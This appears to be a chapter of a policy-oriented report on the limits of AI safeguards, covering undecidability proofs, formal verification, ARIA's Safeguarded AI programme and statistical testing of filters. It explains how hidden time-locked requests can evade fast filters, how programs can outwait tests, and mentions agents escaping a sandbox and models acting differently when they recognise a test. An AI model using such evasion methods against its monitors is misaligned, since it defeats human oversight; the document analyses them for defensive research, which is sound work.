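For the other direction, suppose a perfect guard exists. A computer can then use it to decide whether any given string is forbidden. The guard only has to be right about outputs that the model can produce from the prompt it is given, so the computer must first find a prompt that can produce the string. It tries every combination of prompt and random choices in order until the model outputs the string. This search always ends, because the model can produce any string. The computer then gives the guard that prompt and the string, and the guard's verdict is correct. This procedure decides the policy, so an undecidable policy cannot have a perfect guard.

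Small changes in wording can determine whether a policy is decidable.

| Policy | Can software enforce it perfectly? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| No output contains a given account number | Yes | The guard searches the text |
| No output is a program that deletes the payroll file within 1,000 steps | Yes | The guard runs the program in isolation for 1,000 steps |
| No output is a program that ever deletes the payroll file | No | A perfect guard would solve the halting problem |
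| No output is a false statement of arithmetic | No | This follows from a theorem of Kurt Gödel's |
| No running program deletes the payroll file | Yes | A monitor sees each attempt and stops it |

The last row describes a reference monitor, which waits until the program tries to delete the file and so does not have to predict anything. Amer and colleagues therefore prefer controlling an agent's actions to judging the text that requests them in advance. A monitor does not help when the harm is in the content of a file that the agent is allowed to write, because software then has to judge text again.

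A guard for an undecidable policy makes infinitely many mistakes. If it made only finitely many, an engineer could correct them with a list of exceptions and obtain a perfect guard. For the same reason, a guard that never lets a forbidden output through must block infinitely many permitted ones. These limits also apply when the guard is a powerful language model, since it is also a program.

This theorem is less serious than it sounds, because it concerns the number of strings, and most strings are gibberish that nobody will ever ask for. Amer and colleagues show that for any pattern of ordinary use and any small error rate, some guard lets nothing forbidden through and wrongly blocks permitted outputs less often than that rate. The guard passes only the permitted outputs on a finite list, which is long enough to cover nearly all ordinary use. But somebody has to sort the list correctly into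 permitted and forbidden outputs, and no single algorithm can do that for every list.

Average accuracy is also a poor measure when an attacker chooses the requests. Suppose a share *α* of uses comes from attackers, who succeed with probability *σ* and cause a loss of at least *λ* each time they do. The expected loss per use is then at least *ασλ*, however well the guard handles everyone else. If one use in a million comes from an attacker, 10 per cent of attacks succeed and each success causes a loss of $100 million, the expected loss is $10 per use.

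The researchers also consider a reader with unlimited time and memory who carries out any written instructions exactly. No guard can always tell which messages would lead such a reader to do harm. People are not like this, and the researchers warn that the result is "not a theorem about persuasion".

### What evidence can settle

A regulator may want a safeguard's verdicts to be correct and to come with evidence that someone else can check. Pérez-Acle (2026) examines this requirement in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*. In the paper's setup, an AI assistant writes programs, and a gatekeeper reads the code of each one to decide whether it may run. The gatekeeper has one rulebook for what is allowed and another for what is forbidden. Every verdict needs a certificate, a piece of evidence that a computer can check in finite time. There is no limit on how long the gatekeeper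 can search for one.

Pérez-Acle tests three rules:

- The program must never perform a forbidden act, such as opening a safe.
- What it publishes must not depend on a secret.
- It must eventually answer every request.

For the first rule, a gatekeeper can always prove a violation with a record of the program opening the safe. It cannot always prove compliance, because a finite record does not show what the program will do next. For the other two rules, some compliant programs and some violating programs have no certificate. A program that has not answered yet may only be slow. If a program has published something when given one secret but nothing so far when given another, it may be leaking the secret through its silence, or it may be about to publish the same thing.

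The proof assumes that programs can express any computation and run with unlimited time and memory, and that the rules judge only what a program visibly does. Like the 2021 proof, the theorem does not depend on what counts as harm, because "opening the safe" is an exact operation in the code.

Pérez-Acle also shows how to construct a safe program that a given rulebook fails to certify. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety under that rulebook and opens the safe if it finds one. If the rulebook certified the program, the program would open the safe and so be unsafe. A rulebook that never certifies an unsafe program therefore never certifies this one, so the program is safe because it never finds a certificate to act on. It is barely longer than the software that checks the rulebook's certificates, adding about 940 characters in trials with four simple checkers.

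Programs like this are rare unless somebody writes them on purpose. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million short programs at random and found that about 1.6 per cent of them were unsafe. Among the longest programs, a test that ran each one for 8 steps missed 30.2 per cent of the unsafe ones. A 32-step test missed 0.2 per cent, and a 128-step test missed none. But an attacker who knows the length of the test can write a program that waits until the test is over before doing anything unsafe. Results from random programs therefore give little indication of how well a gatekeeper would do against a determined attacker.

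### Finite machines and the price of certainty

Real models stop after a certain length, and real computers have finite memory, so only a finite number of outputs are possible. A guard that compared each output with a list of all the forbidden ones would make no errors. Every policy, including all of those in the table, is therefore decidable in principle.

This escape is mostly theoretical. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments can write 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ different answers of exactly 1,000 fragments, far too many to list in a universe with only about 10⁸⁰ observable atoms. Many policies can be checked without such a list, but Amer and colleagues prove that if a policy is undecidable, no single algorithm can produce the right guard for every length limit.

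For programs, the natural limit is running time. If a program may run for at most an hour, the gatekeeper can find out whether it opens the safe by running it in isolation for an hour. Pérez-Acle proves that no checker that is always right can be much faster than this on every program. An attacker can write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. This works if the checker finishes well before the hour is up, because the program then has time left to act.

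Running a program in a sandbox for an hour is practical. A program with finite memory must eventually repeat itself, so a checker can still work without a time limit, but the wait can be far too long. A program with 300 bits of memory, about as much as 38 characters of text, has roughly 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states.

A checker can be much faster if it can reject any program it is unsure about. Linux takes this approach with eBPF, a way of adding small programs to the operating system's core. A verifier admits only the programs it can prove safe, so it also rejects some harmless ones. This is possible because the theorems rule out only a checker that rejects every unsafe program and accepts every safe one. Rice's theorem therefore doesn't prevent a company from accepting only programs written in an easily checked style.

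A safe checker also rejects useful programs. Pérez-Acle measured this loss across every possible program in a very simple family, using the crudest safe rule, which admits a program only if the forbidden act appears nowhere in it. The rule admitted 71.9 per cent of the harmless programs with three internal states, but only 47.3 per cent of those with five. A better rule would admit more, but somebody has to invent it and show that it is safe.

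Amer and colleagues add that blocking too much can be dangerous, because a filter might block a warning, a remedy or a criticism of the filter's own rules. They don't claim that any particular filter has done so, and the danger is probably small for many subjects outside medicine and computer security. A developer that blocks more than it needs to should therefore measure what its users lose.

### Harmful requests in disguise

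Even where a perfect filter exists, it may be too slow to use. Filters on commercial models generally use far less computing power than the models themselves, and *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) shows how an attacker could exploit the difference.

Their method uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make but slow to solve. The solver repeatedly squares a number, keeping only the remainder after division by *n*, the product of two secret primes. For example, if *n* = 7 × 11 = 77 and the solver starts with 2, ten squarings give the remainders 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. Whoever chose the primes can skip most of this work by dividing 2¹⁰ by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, which leaves 4, and computing 2⁴ = 16. With primes hundreds of digits long and billions of squarings, the maker still needs only a moment, while everyone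 else has to do the squarings one after another.

The attacker encrypts a harmful request using the puzzle's answer as the key. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like a series of coin flips, and the attacker uses those flips to choose the words of an innocent-looking message. If "Hi" and "Hello" are equally likely openings, one flip decides between them. The result reads like an ordinary message, because ordinary messages also vary at random. The model recovers the flips from the words, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and obeys it. A filter that runs much faster than the model lacks the time to solve the puzzle, and without the answer it cannot tell the message from a harmless one.

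The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- Time-lock puzzles exist.
- The filter is significantly faster than the model.
- The filter cannot see the model's weights while it is in use.
- Innocent messages vary enough to hide a request in.
- The model contains a routine for decoding such messages.

The last assumption limits the result most. Developers do not knowingly build such a routine into their models. An attacker could instead put decoding instructions in the prompt of an ordinary model, but those would be visible to a filter. Ball and colleagues concede that their model is contrived, but reply that contrived flaws have become real before. In 2016 a thief took more than $60 million from contracts on the Ethereum cryptocurrency network through a weakness previously regarded as theoretical. The theorem is most relevant to an operator who doesn't trust whoever made the model, since a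 saboteur could add the decoding routine during training.

They also prove stronger results under other assumptions. If the model shares a secret key with the attacker, even a filter slower than the model cannot detect the hidden requests in any practical amount of time. Output filters can also fail when harm is hard to recognise, and the researchers give the example of a business plan that cuts costs by quietly steering the company away from certain kinds of client. The theorem on output filters assumes that neither the model nor the filter has access to the standard of harm, so it does not apply to harms that a filter can easily recognise, such as a recipe for a known poison.

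Ball and colleagues prove that no method of building external filters works for every possible model. This is narrower than their conclusion that such filters cannot make a model safe, since a filter may still work well on a particular model. The main theorem also doesn't cover classifiers that read a model's activations, as some of Anthropic's do, because they have access to its internal calculations. Once the model has decoded a hidden request, that request has to be present in those calculations in some form, though a saboteur might disguise it.

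Nearly all of these results assume that certain problems are hard, which is unproved and can turn out to be wrong. If somebody found a fast way to do repeated squaring, for example, the main theorem would need a different puzzle. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Some newer time-lock puzzles use problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), which cryptographers expect to resist quantum computers. Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, reports a theoretical quantum attack that slightly weakens the mathematics behind two post-quantum encryption standards but poses no practical risk.

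### Arguments from Gödel's theorem

Gödel proved in 1931 that no consistent, finite set of rules can prove every truth about whole numbers, so no guard can block every false statement of arithmetic without also blocking some true ones. However, an algorithm can decide every statement that involves addition but not multiplication. Few people want a filter for false arithmetic, and attempts to draw a broader conclusion from Gödel are less convincing.

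In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025), a researcher at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, tries to prove that some harmful prompts will get past any set of guardrails. The proof adapts a version of Gödel's theorem about the length of programs. For any proof checker, there is a forbidden prompt *x* and a number *n* such that every program that outputs *x* is longer than *n*, but the checker can never confirm this.

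That fact is about how far the prompt can be compressed, which has no bearing on whether the prompt is harmful or whether a filter will catch it. A text search can perfectly enforce a policy of blocking every prompt that contains the word "bomb", even if nobody can prove how compressible some of those prompts are. The proof also relies on a program that runs through all forbidden prompts up to a given length. If an algorithm can pick out the forbidden prompts, a filter can use it to block them.

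Vassilev offers a second version for real models, which accept prompts only up to a certain length. In one of the proof's two cases, the statement about program length is false, and Vassilev treats the checker's failure to prove a false statement as confirming the theorem. The length limit also makes the list of forbidden prompts finite, so a perfect filter exists in principle. Vassilev is right that nobody has the resources to test every prompt, but that is a practical limit, and showing it doesn't require Gödel's theorem.

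The paper's better argument is that the wording of a request often does not reveal its purpose. This restates the dual-use problem and can be made without a theorem. Vassilev also gives sensible practical advice to keep searching for new attacks and update the rules to cover them.

### What lawmakers can ask for

Amer and colleagues want policymakers to avoid both doomsaying and "demands for impossible safeguards". If a law forbade a model from ever producing content defined by its meaning or effect, no inspection of outputs could guarantee compliance. They recommend setting a tolerated error rate instead, for a stated pattern of use and kind of attacker. For example, a regulator could require that a team of experts with 100 hours and no access to the weights fail to get usable help with a listed weapon in at least 99 of 100 attempts. Unlike a duty to keep AI "always under human control",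 this is a requirement that a developer can be tested against.

The theorems suggest three questions for anyone who proposes a system or a restriction. What exactly is the assurance, and which parts rest on proof, measurement or only expectation? What harm might the restriction itself do? And who has the information, time and authority to challenge the system, change its rules or suspend it? Having a person merely click to approve each step does not answer the third question.

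Pérez-Acle advises wording a rule so that a program can comply through a visible act, because evidence can establish that the program did something. "File a signed record before touching any data" is easier to certify than "Never misuse the data" because once the record is filed, nothing the program does later can undo its compliance, whereas misuse could still happen at any time. But a program can file the record and then misuse the data, so lawmakers who regulate only what is easy to certify may get paperwork without making the program safer. For the rules that matter more, Pérez-Acle suggests blocking forbidden acts as they occur, setting time limits, or accepting a checker that rejects some harmless programs.

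None of the American or European texts requires a perfect safeguard, so these theorems are not a reason to vote against those texts. Amer and colleagues call it a moral failure to use the impossibility of perfection to escape responsibility. Their theorem sets no minimum for how often a filter must fail in ordinary use, so a developer whose filter misses one harmful request in twenty cannot use the theorem to explain that failure rate.

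## What can be proved about an AI system

No method can check every possible program, but engineers can prove properties of particular programs. They start by stating a verification problem, which consists of a system, a set of inputs, and a property that should hold for every input in the set. A program called a verifier then proves the property, finds an input for which the property fails (a counterexample), or stops without an answer.

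Researchers have so far proved only narrow facts about language models, such as how the last step of a filter behaves or the minimum chance of a harmful reply to one prompt. They can prove much more about ordinary software, and AI is making those proofs far easier to produce, but someone still has to state exactly what the software should do.

### A network with two neurons

A neural network consists mostly of weighted sums, each followed by a simple rule. One common rule, max(0, *z*), keeps a positive sum and replaces a negative one with zero. Suppose a tiny network takes two numbers, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each between 0 and 1, and computes

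*y* = max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂) + max(0, *x*₂ − *x*₁).

An engineer wants to prove that *y* is never more than 1.5. This is true because at most one of the two terms can be positive at a time, so *y* is the distance between *x*₁ and *x*₂, which is at most 1.

The method of proof that needs the least computation is interval arithmetic, which tracks the lowest and highest value that each step could produce. The difference *x*₁ − *x*₂ is between −1 and 1, so the first term is between 0 and 1, and so is the second. Adding them gives a *y* between 0 and 2, which is correct but neither proves nor disproves the engineer's claim. Interval arithmetic treats the two terms as independent, so it allows for both to equal 1 at once.

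More careful methods do better, at a price.

| Method | Highest *y* it allows | Work required |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 2 | One pass through the network |
| Interval arithmetic after halving each input's range | 1 | Four passes here, 2ⁿ for *n* inputs |
| A straight-line limit on each neuron | 1 | About one pass, but errors build up in deep networks |
| Every combination of neurons on and off | 1 | Up to four cases here, up to 2ᵏ for *k* neurons |

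The straight-line method replaces max(0, *z*) with (*z* + 1)/2, which is never smaller when *z* is between −1 and 1. Applying this to both terms gives (*x*₁ − *x*₂ + 1)/2 + (*x*₂ − *x*₁ + 1)/2, which equals 1 because the inputs cancel out. This limit is exact here only by luck. When *z* is 0, the line allows a value of 0.5 although the neuron produces 0. Over dozens of layers, such errors can make the final limit useless.

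The last method is exact, but the number of cases can double with every neuron. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues verified networks of 300 neurons each, built for an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Each network has in principle 2³⁰⁰ cases, though their method skipped nearly all of them. By 2022 the annual contest for verification tools included an image classifier with 138 million weights, but each claim covered only small changes to one picture. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 20,000 times as many weights as that classifier.

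Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that even a model with a few billion weights is far too large for these tools. Rounding is another problem, because a proof that treats the weights as exact numbers may not apply to the model that actually runs.

Text also makes it hard to choose the set of inputs a proof should cover. A tiny change to a picture rarely alters what it shows, so an engineer can try to prove that a classifier gives the same answer for every slightly altered copy. But adding the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence, and nobody has a good way to describe all the sentences that mean roughly the same as a given one.

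### The last step of a filter

*Beyond Red-Teaming* (Kezins, Ekka and colleagues, 2026) avoids both difficulties by verifying only the last step of a filter. In that step, a typical classifier multiplies each activation it has computed from the text by a weight, adds the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. It flags the text if the score is above a threshold.

The researchers trained three classifiers to recognise toxic language, building on the models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. They ran 10,000 toxic texts through each one and drew a box around the resulting activations, using the lowest and highest value in each direction. They then checked whether every point in the box would score above the threshold.

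Interval arithmetic gives an exact answer here because the last step uses each activation only once, whereas the two-neuron network used the same difference twice. To find the lowest score in a box, the verifier takes the low end of each activation's range if its weight is positive and the high end if its weight is negative. Suppose two activations have weights 2 and −1 and ranges of 1 to 3 and 0 to 4. The lowest total is 2 × 1 − 4 = −2, which becomes a score of about 0.12. If the threshold is 0.5, the box contains points that the filter would let through.

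Every box failed for all three classifiers, even when the researchers used several smaller boxes instead of one. A failure proves that some list of activations inside the box gets a passing score, but not that any text produces that list, and the researchers cannot turn such a list back into words. The boxes also missed many toxic texts. The single box for the Llama classifier contained only 23 per cent of new ones, so it would have left most toxic language uncovered even if it had passed.

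Ordinary testing had already found the problem. Some of the texts the researchers had used to draw the boxes had scores between 0.002 and 0.07, far below any threshold, so a box around all the texts was bound to contain a failure. The method would be more valuable if a box passed, because the proof would then cover every point in it, including those nobody had tried.

The researchers also replaced the boxes with bell-shaped probability distributions fitted to the toxic texts, and calculated how much of each distribution would score above the threshold. With the threshold that best balanced the two kinds of error, the share was 90 per cent for GPT-2, 80 per cent for Llama and 55 per cent for BERT. A lower threshold raised BERT's share to 100 per cent, but the classifier then wrongly flagged 59 of 100 harmless test texts, up from 6. These percentages describe the distributions, not real texts.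 In a separate test, the Llama classifier caught all 100 toxic texts. Its calculated share was probably lower because the distribution fitted its activations poorly.

All of this work covers toxic-language classifiers that the researchers built themselves. A developer could apply the same method to a commercial filter for weapons requests, but would need thousands of examples to draw the box.

### The replies to one prompt

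A language model can reply to the same prompt in different ways. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) proves a lower bound on the chance that a model's reply to one fixed prompt will be harmful.

The probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its fragments. Suppose a model asked for something dangerous begins with "Certainly" once in 1,000 times, and then gives a harmful answer one time in five. Those replies contribute 0.001 × 0.2 = 0.0002 to the total chance of harm. If the researchers find another harmful branch with a probability of 0.00003, the total is at least 0.00023, because the branches they haven't explored can only add to it. They use the model's activations to steer the search towards harmful replies. If they steer it poorly, the minimum they calculate is lower but still valid.

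In one test, the researchers asked Llama 3.2 3B for the ingredients of an explosive and counted a reply as harmful if it contained any of three chemical names. They allowed each method about 1,000 generated fragments. Ordinary sampling found no harmful replies, so it could show only, with 95 per cent confidence, that the chance of one was at most about 5 per cent. The new search proved that the chance was at least about 6 in 10 million. For Microsoft's Phi-4, asked a similar question, the highest proven minimum was about 3 in 100 trillion.

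The researchers proved only a lower limit on the probability of a harmful reply, which can disprove a claim that a model is safe but cannot prove one. If a regulator allowed one harmful reply in 10 million to this prompt, the researchers would have proved that Llama failed. To prove an upper limit in the same way, they would have to follow enough harmless replies to account for nearly all of the probability, which is rarely practical because even short replies can take so many forms.

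The proof is also limited by how well the test identifies harm. In another experiment, the researchers asked how to break into a neighbour's Wi-Fi and counted as harmful any reply that named one of three programs. One such reply warned that hacking was illegal before naming a program for network-related tasks, which many readers would not call harmful. Each result also holds only for a single prompt and a single setting of the model's randomness, while an attacker can try other prompts. Nazeri and colleagues plan to extend the method to collections of prompts.

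### A world model, a specification and a verifier

The most ambitious plan for proof leaves the neural network alone. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose checking what an AI system wants to do before it does it. The 17 authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Their design has three parts:

- a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings;
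- a safety specification, which states in mathematical terms which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which proves that a proposed action meets the specification according to the world model.

An action goes ahead only if the verifier approves it, so the network can be any size and nobody needs to understand how it works. The provable limits on agents work in a similar way, but they check simple facts, such as whether an address is on a list, while the verifier has to predict an action's consequences.

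The proposal accepts probabilistic guarantees, such as a verifier's proof that the chance of an accident is below one in a million. The designers can also allow for mistakes in the world model. If the model has at most a chance *ε* of being wrong at each step, a plan that is provably safe in the model for *n* steps should be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − *ε*)ⁿ. If *ε* is one in 1,000, that lower bound is 90 per cent over 100 steps but only 37 per cent over 1,000. Long plans therefore need either a very accurate model or frequent new checks.

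Dalrymple and colleagues give eight example tasks, ranging from nearly practical to very distant. In these four, the specification becomes steadily harder to write.

| Task | Specification | World model |
|---|---|---|
| Translate a program into another language | The new program does what the old one did and lacks listed kinds of security flaw | The inputs to expect and what an attacker can do |
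| Drive a car | A ranked set of rules on safety and traffic | Roads, weather, the car's parts, and other people's behaviour |
| Screen orders for synthetic DNA | Reject sequences that could help produce pathogens or toxins | How the structure of a molecule relates to disease |
| Help in the home | Do the chores and let no harm come to people | The layout of homes and the limits of the robot |

The idea has had some official influence. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists "guaranteed safety by design" among its research directions. The EU Code uses the phrase "high-assurance quantitative safety guarantees", which Dalrymple and colleagues also use to define their approach.

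Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, two of the 17 authors, had made a stronger proposal in a 2023 paper, calling provably safe systems the only path to controllable AI of human-level generality. They want the proofs to extend to the hardware, because attackers have broken into formally verified software by exploiting the physical properties of the chips it ran on. Sensors, memory and processors would each come with a proof, and engineers would combine the proofs as they combined the parts. Examples of such hardware include a DNA synthesiser that cannot make certain pathogens, and a chip that works only in permitted places or erases its secret keys if anyone tampers with it.

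They would also replace neural networks, where possible, with ordinary programs that people can verify. An AI system would learn a skill, and other tools would then extract the method and write it out as code. This cannot work for every skill. *The Singapore Consensus* gives the example of a physicist, who could typically program a method for steering a rocket but not the one their own brain uses to recognise their mother. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that hand-checkable software will match machine learning at the tasks it does best. If it doesn't, companies will go on using neural networks for those tasks, and the risks will remain.

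### Nobody can write down "causes no harm"

The main objection to guaranteed safe AI is that nobody can turn "causes no harm" into an exact specification, or model the world well enough to check it. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) illustrates the second problem with the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers proved that the onboard software would not fail because of its own bugs, but the proof did not cover the landing itself or what would happen if a transistor broke. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly a fifth of the risk to software. On that estimate, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50 to 40 per cent.

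Living things are much harder to model than spacecraft. Dickson argues that scientists would have to simulate a new virus and all 36 trillion or so cells of the body over several years to predict precisely what the virus would do to a person. In 2022, a leading project simulated one unusually simple cell for 20 minutes. Scientists would also need accurate starting data, and a recent map of one-millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes.

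For misinformation, it isn't even clear what to model. A genuine photograph can mislead if someone presents it in the wrong context. Likewise, whether a chatbot's answer misinforms anyone depends on who repeats it, where, and to whom. Hatfield-Dodds puts the general complaint about world models this way: "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit."

Nora Ammann, another of the 17 authors, answers these points in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Ammann's main reply is that a model can be accurate without being exact. A model that predicts only that a machine's temperature will stay below 50 degrees may be right even if it cannot predict the exact temperature. Similarly, scientists could guarantee that a virus cannot infect people without simulating a body. They could check each of the virus's proteins against each protein on the surface of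 human cells, and approve the virus only if no pair would let it in. This check would err on the side of safety by also rejecting some useful gene therapies.

This is a good answer to the claim that only a full simulation would be enough. But it changes the specification from "harmless" to "unable to enter human cells by itself", and a sequence can do harm in other ways. For example, Dickson mentions that somebody could insert it directly into a cell's DNA. Each route to harm needs its own rule, and the proof covers only the routes that somebody thought of.

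Ammann's reply about time is stronger. A system can have two controllers, an advanced one and a simple, cautious backup. The verifier only has to prove, a couple of steps ahead, that the backup could still bring the system to safety, rather than that the advanced controller will be safe forever. If that is no longer certain, the backup takes over. For example, a power company could let an AI system balance its grid as long as the old control software could always recover from the AI's next move. This works only where a safe fallback exists. A grid may have one, but there is none for a model whose weights have been published.

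Dalrymple and colleagues add that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that theirs at least makes them explicit, so regulators can challenge them. They also argue that if an AI system can plan well enough to threaten humanity, it must be possible to model the world fairly accurately. This second argument is weaker, because a dangerous plan has to work only once, while the safety model has to be right about every plan the system might propose.

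The two sides also disagree about whether anyone could rely on a proof they had not produced themselves. Dickson points out that a customer who uses a chatbot over the internet cannot tell whether the proof describes the system they are using. Ammann would use a cryptographic signature to tie each proof to a particular system, along with tamper-resistant hardware. These measures would help a great deal, but somebody would have to inspect the hardware.

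The two sides nearly agree about the systems that most concern legislators. Ammann concedes that guaranteed safe AI is not a promising way to build safe chatbots, because language is such an open domain that "formally specifying safety seems intractable". It suits well-understood systems better, such as electricity grids and supply chains. One reader, commenting on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, asked how anybody could model human psychology this way, and what share of economically valuable work would be left if AI did only tasks with provable answers. These are fair questions for anyone who wants to make such proofs compulsory, because frontier laws mostly concern general-purpose models, which customers buy largely for work that nobody can specify completely.

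### ARIA changes course

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder, is funding tests of these ideas through a £59 million programme called *Safeguarded AI*, which runs from mid-2024 to late 2027. Dalrymple directed it at first, and Ammann has since taken over.

ARIA originally planned to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. It hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should be used only through gatekeepers like the one Dalrymple and colleagues describe. The plan included £18 million to train specialised AI systems to use the programme's tools.

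Dalrymple cancelled that part in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than expected, so ordinary commercial models would probably soon have the skills the money was meant to develop. ARIA moved the £18 million into the tools themselves. It later dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and made cybersecurity the first priority. Existing projects, including one on the supply of medicines, continue.

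The programme has also given up the political part of its plan. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. ARIA had also designed the programme for a world in which companies might not offer risky dual-use models openly, and it acknowledges that this expectation proved wrong. Companies now sell such models to the public, so the programme concentrates on making the rest of society harder to attack.

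Dalrymple's leading candidate for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall. It would protect the internet connections that electricity grids, water systems and air traffic control now use in place of dedicated wires. A funding call that closed on 1 July 2026 invited some teams to build and verify security-critical components and others to attack them. A verified firewall is a much more modest goal than a provably harmless AI system, but it is far more likely to work because engineers can say exactly which messages a firewall should let through.

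### When AI writes the proofs

Dickson expected AI to help with proofs, but to help with models and specifications only when it was too late. The prediction about proofs has come true quickly. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which dozens of AI agents had written in 11 days under one researcher. In October the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about the building blocks of symmetry whose human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. Dozens of agents wrote it in 24 days and found errors, most of them minor, in the published arguments.

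A proof checker checks every step of such proofs, so nobody has to trust the agents that write them. The checker itself can be a few hundred lines of code. A proof is also harder to fake than a passing test result. An agent can pass a test with a program that handles only the test cases, but a proof has to cover every case in its statement.

In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported that proving the correctness of seL4, an operating-system core with about 8,700 lines of code, had taken about 20 person-years. A programme run by DARPA, the American military research agency, later put seL4 and other verified components into real systems, including a helicopter that carried people, and the components withstood sustained red-teaming. Few companies can spend 20 person-years on 8,700 lines, but if AI agents can do comparable work in weeks, verification becomes practical for much more of the software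 that safeguards depend on.

The package service through which OpenAI's agents escaped their sandbox in July is an obvious candidate for proof. Engineers could specify, for example, that such a service forwards only package requests and that nothing inside the sandbox can write to it. Proving both properties would have ruled out such an escape through the service, provided that the hardware and everything else beneath the service worked as assumed.

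Ammann argues that this kind of work favours defenders more than AI bug-finding tools do, since attackers can use those tools too. Once a program has been proved to have no flaws of a certain kind, even a better search will not find one. The advantage will take years to spread, because most of the world's software has no proof and no written specification. The easiest place to start is with old programs that people want to replace. The old program can serve as the specification, so the agents only have to prove that the new one behaves the same way. The new program would also keep the old one's mistakes, unless somebody listed them as exceptions.

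In most other cases, people have to write the specification, and they can get it wrong. Mathematicians rarely have this problem. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2, and anyone can check that the agents proved that statement. Software requirements are longer and easier to get wrong. Suppose a company asks for a program that sorts a list, and specifies only that the output must be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and an agent could quickly prove that it does. The company also has to specify that the output contains exactly the same items as the input.

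The safety definition in McCann's proofs about Mashin had a gap of this kind. The proof checker could not have caught it because the proofs were valid.

A false claim cannot be proved, even if proofs become easier to produce. A developer might want to prove that its model never helps anyone build a weapon, but if some jailbreak makes the model help, no such proof exists, no matter how many agents search for one. The developer would have to change the model until the claim was true, or prove something narrower about the software around it.

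As agents take over the search for proofs, Ammann expects trust to depend mainly on the specifications and the assumptions behind them. ARIA is therefore paying for tools that help people write and check both. An AI assistant can look for surprising behaviour that a draft specification would allow, such as a sorting program returning an empty list, and ask the person writing it whether they meant to permit that. The answer is obvious for a sorting program, but people affected by a rule about acceptable risk may disagree about what it should allow. ARIA has also funded research on how they could settle such questions together.

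## Testing whether a safeguard is good enough

Nobody can prove that a frontier model will refuse every harmful request or always follow its instructions, so regulators have to rely on other evidence, mostly test results. Good results can show that a safeguard seldom fails in conditions like those of the test. They are much weaker evidence of how well it works against an attacker who searches for failures, or in a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test. Someone, such as the developer, a private assessor or a government official, also has to choose the tests and decide what result is good enough.

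### What a clean record can show

With no failures in *n* independent trials, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. An agent that never exceeds its permissions in a test of 3,000 tasks drawn at random from its customers' work might still exceed them in up to about 0.1 per cent of such tasks.

A failure rate of 0.1 per cent would mean 10,000 failures in 10 million similar tasks. The true number might be zero, but 3,000 tests are too few to tell. Even a few failures during testing would raise the upper bound on the failure rate considerably.

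| Failures in 3,000 tests | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in 10 million similar tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% | 10,000 |
| 1 | 0.16% | 16,000 |
| 3 | 0.26% | 26,000 |
| 10 | 0.57% | 57,000 |

The testers would need three million clean results to bring the bound down to one in a million. That may be feasible for short chatbot answers, which software can produce and grade in bulk, but not for agent tasks that take a day each and need an expert to check them.

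The formula assumes that the trials are independent. If testers write 30 questions and make 100 rewordings of each, and the safeguard treats all the rewordings alike, they have in effect run only 30 trials, and the bound is about 10 per cent. Selective reporting can also mislead. If a developer tests 20 versions of a safeguard that each fail 0.1 per cent of the time, there is about a 64 per cent chance that at least one will get through 3,000 tests without a failure by luck. A regulator who sees only that version's results will overestimate how reliable it is.

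### Attackers, and models that recognise a test

An attacker can search for the requests a filter misses, so a test on randomly chosen requests can overstate how well the filter works. Suppose a filter misses one harmful request in 10,000. It would have about a 74 per cent chance of blocking all 3,000 harmful requests in a random test. But an attacker who used software to try 50,000 wordings would almost certainly find one that worked, and could then reuse it, so the same filter would fail every time.

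Testers can partly avoid this problem by counting attackers instead of requests. None of Anthropic's 183 volunteers found a universal jailbreak for its prototype classifiers in 2025. By the 3/*n* rule, up to 1.6 per cent of similar people making a similar effort might still succeed, and only one of them would need to publish the method for others to use it. The bound does not cover people with more skill, more time or a new idea. A participant in the company's later public challenge found a universal jailbreak.

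Test results are also less reliable when a model can recognise that it is being tested. China's Framework 3.0 lists this ability among the risks of AI. The break-ins that Anthropic reviewed in 2026 are more direct evidence that a model's behaviour can depend on whether it thinks its surroundings are real. One model stopped its attack once it concluded that the target was real, while Mythos 5 kept going until the evidence was unambiguous.

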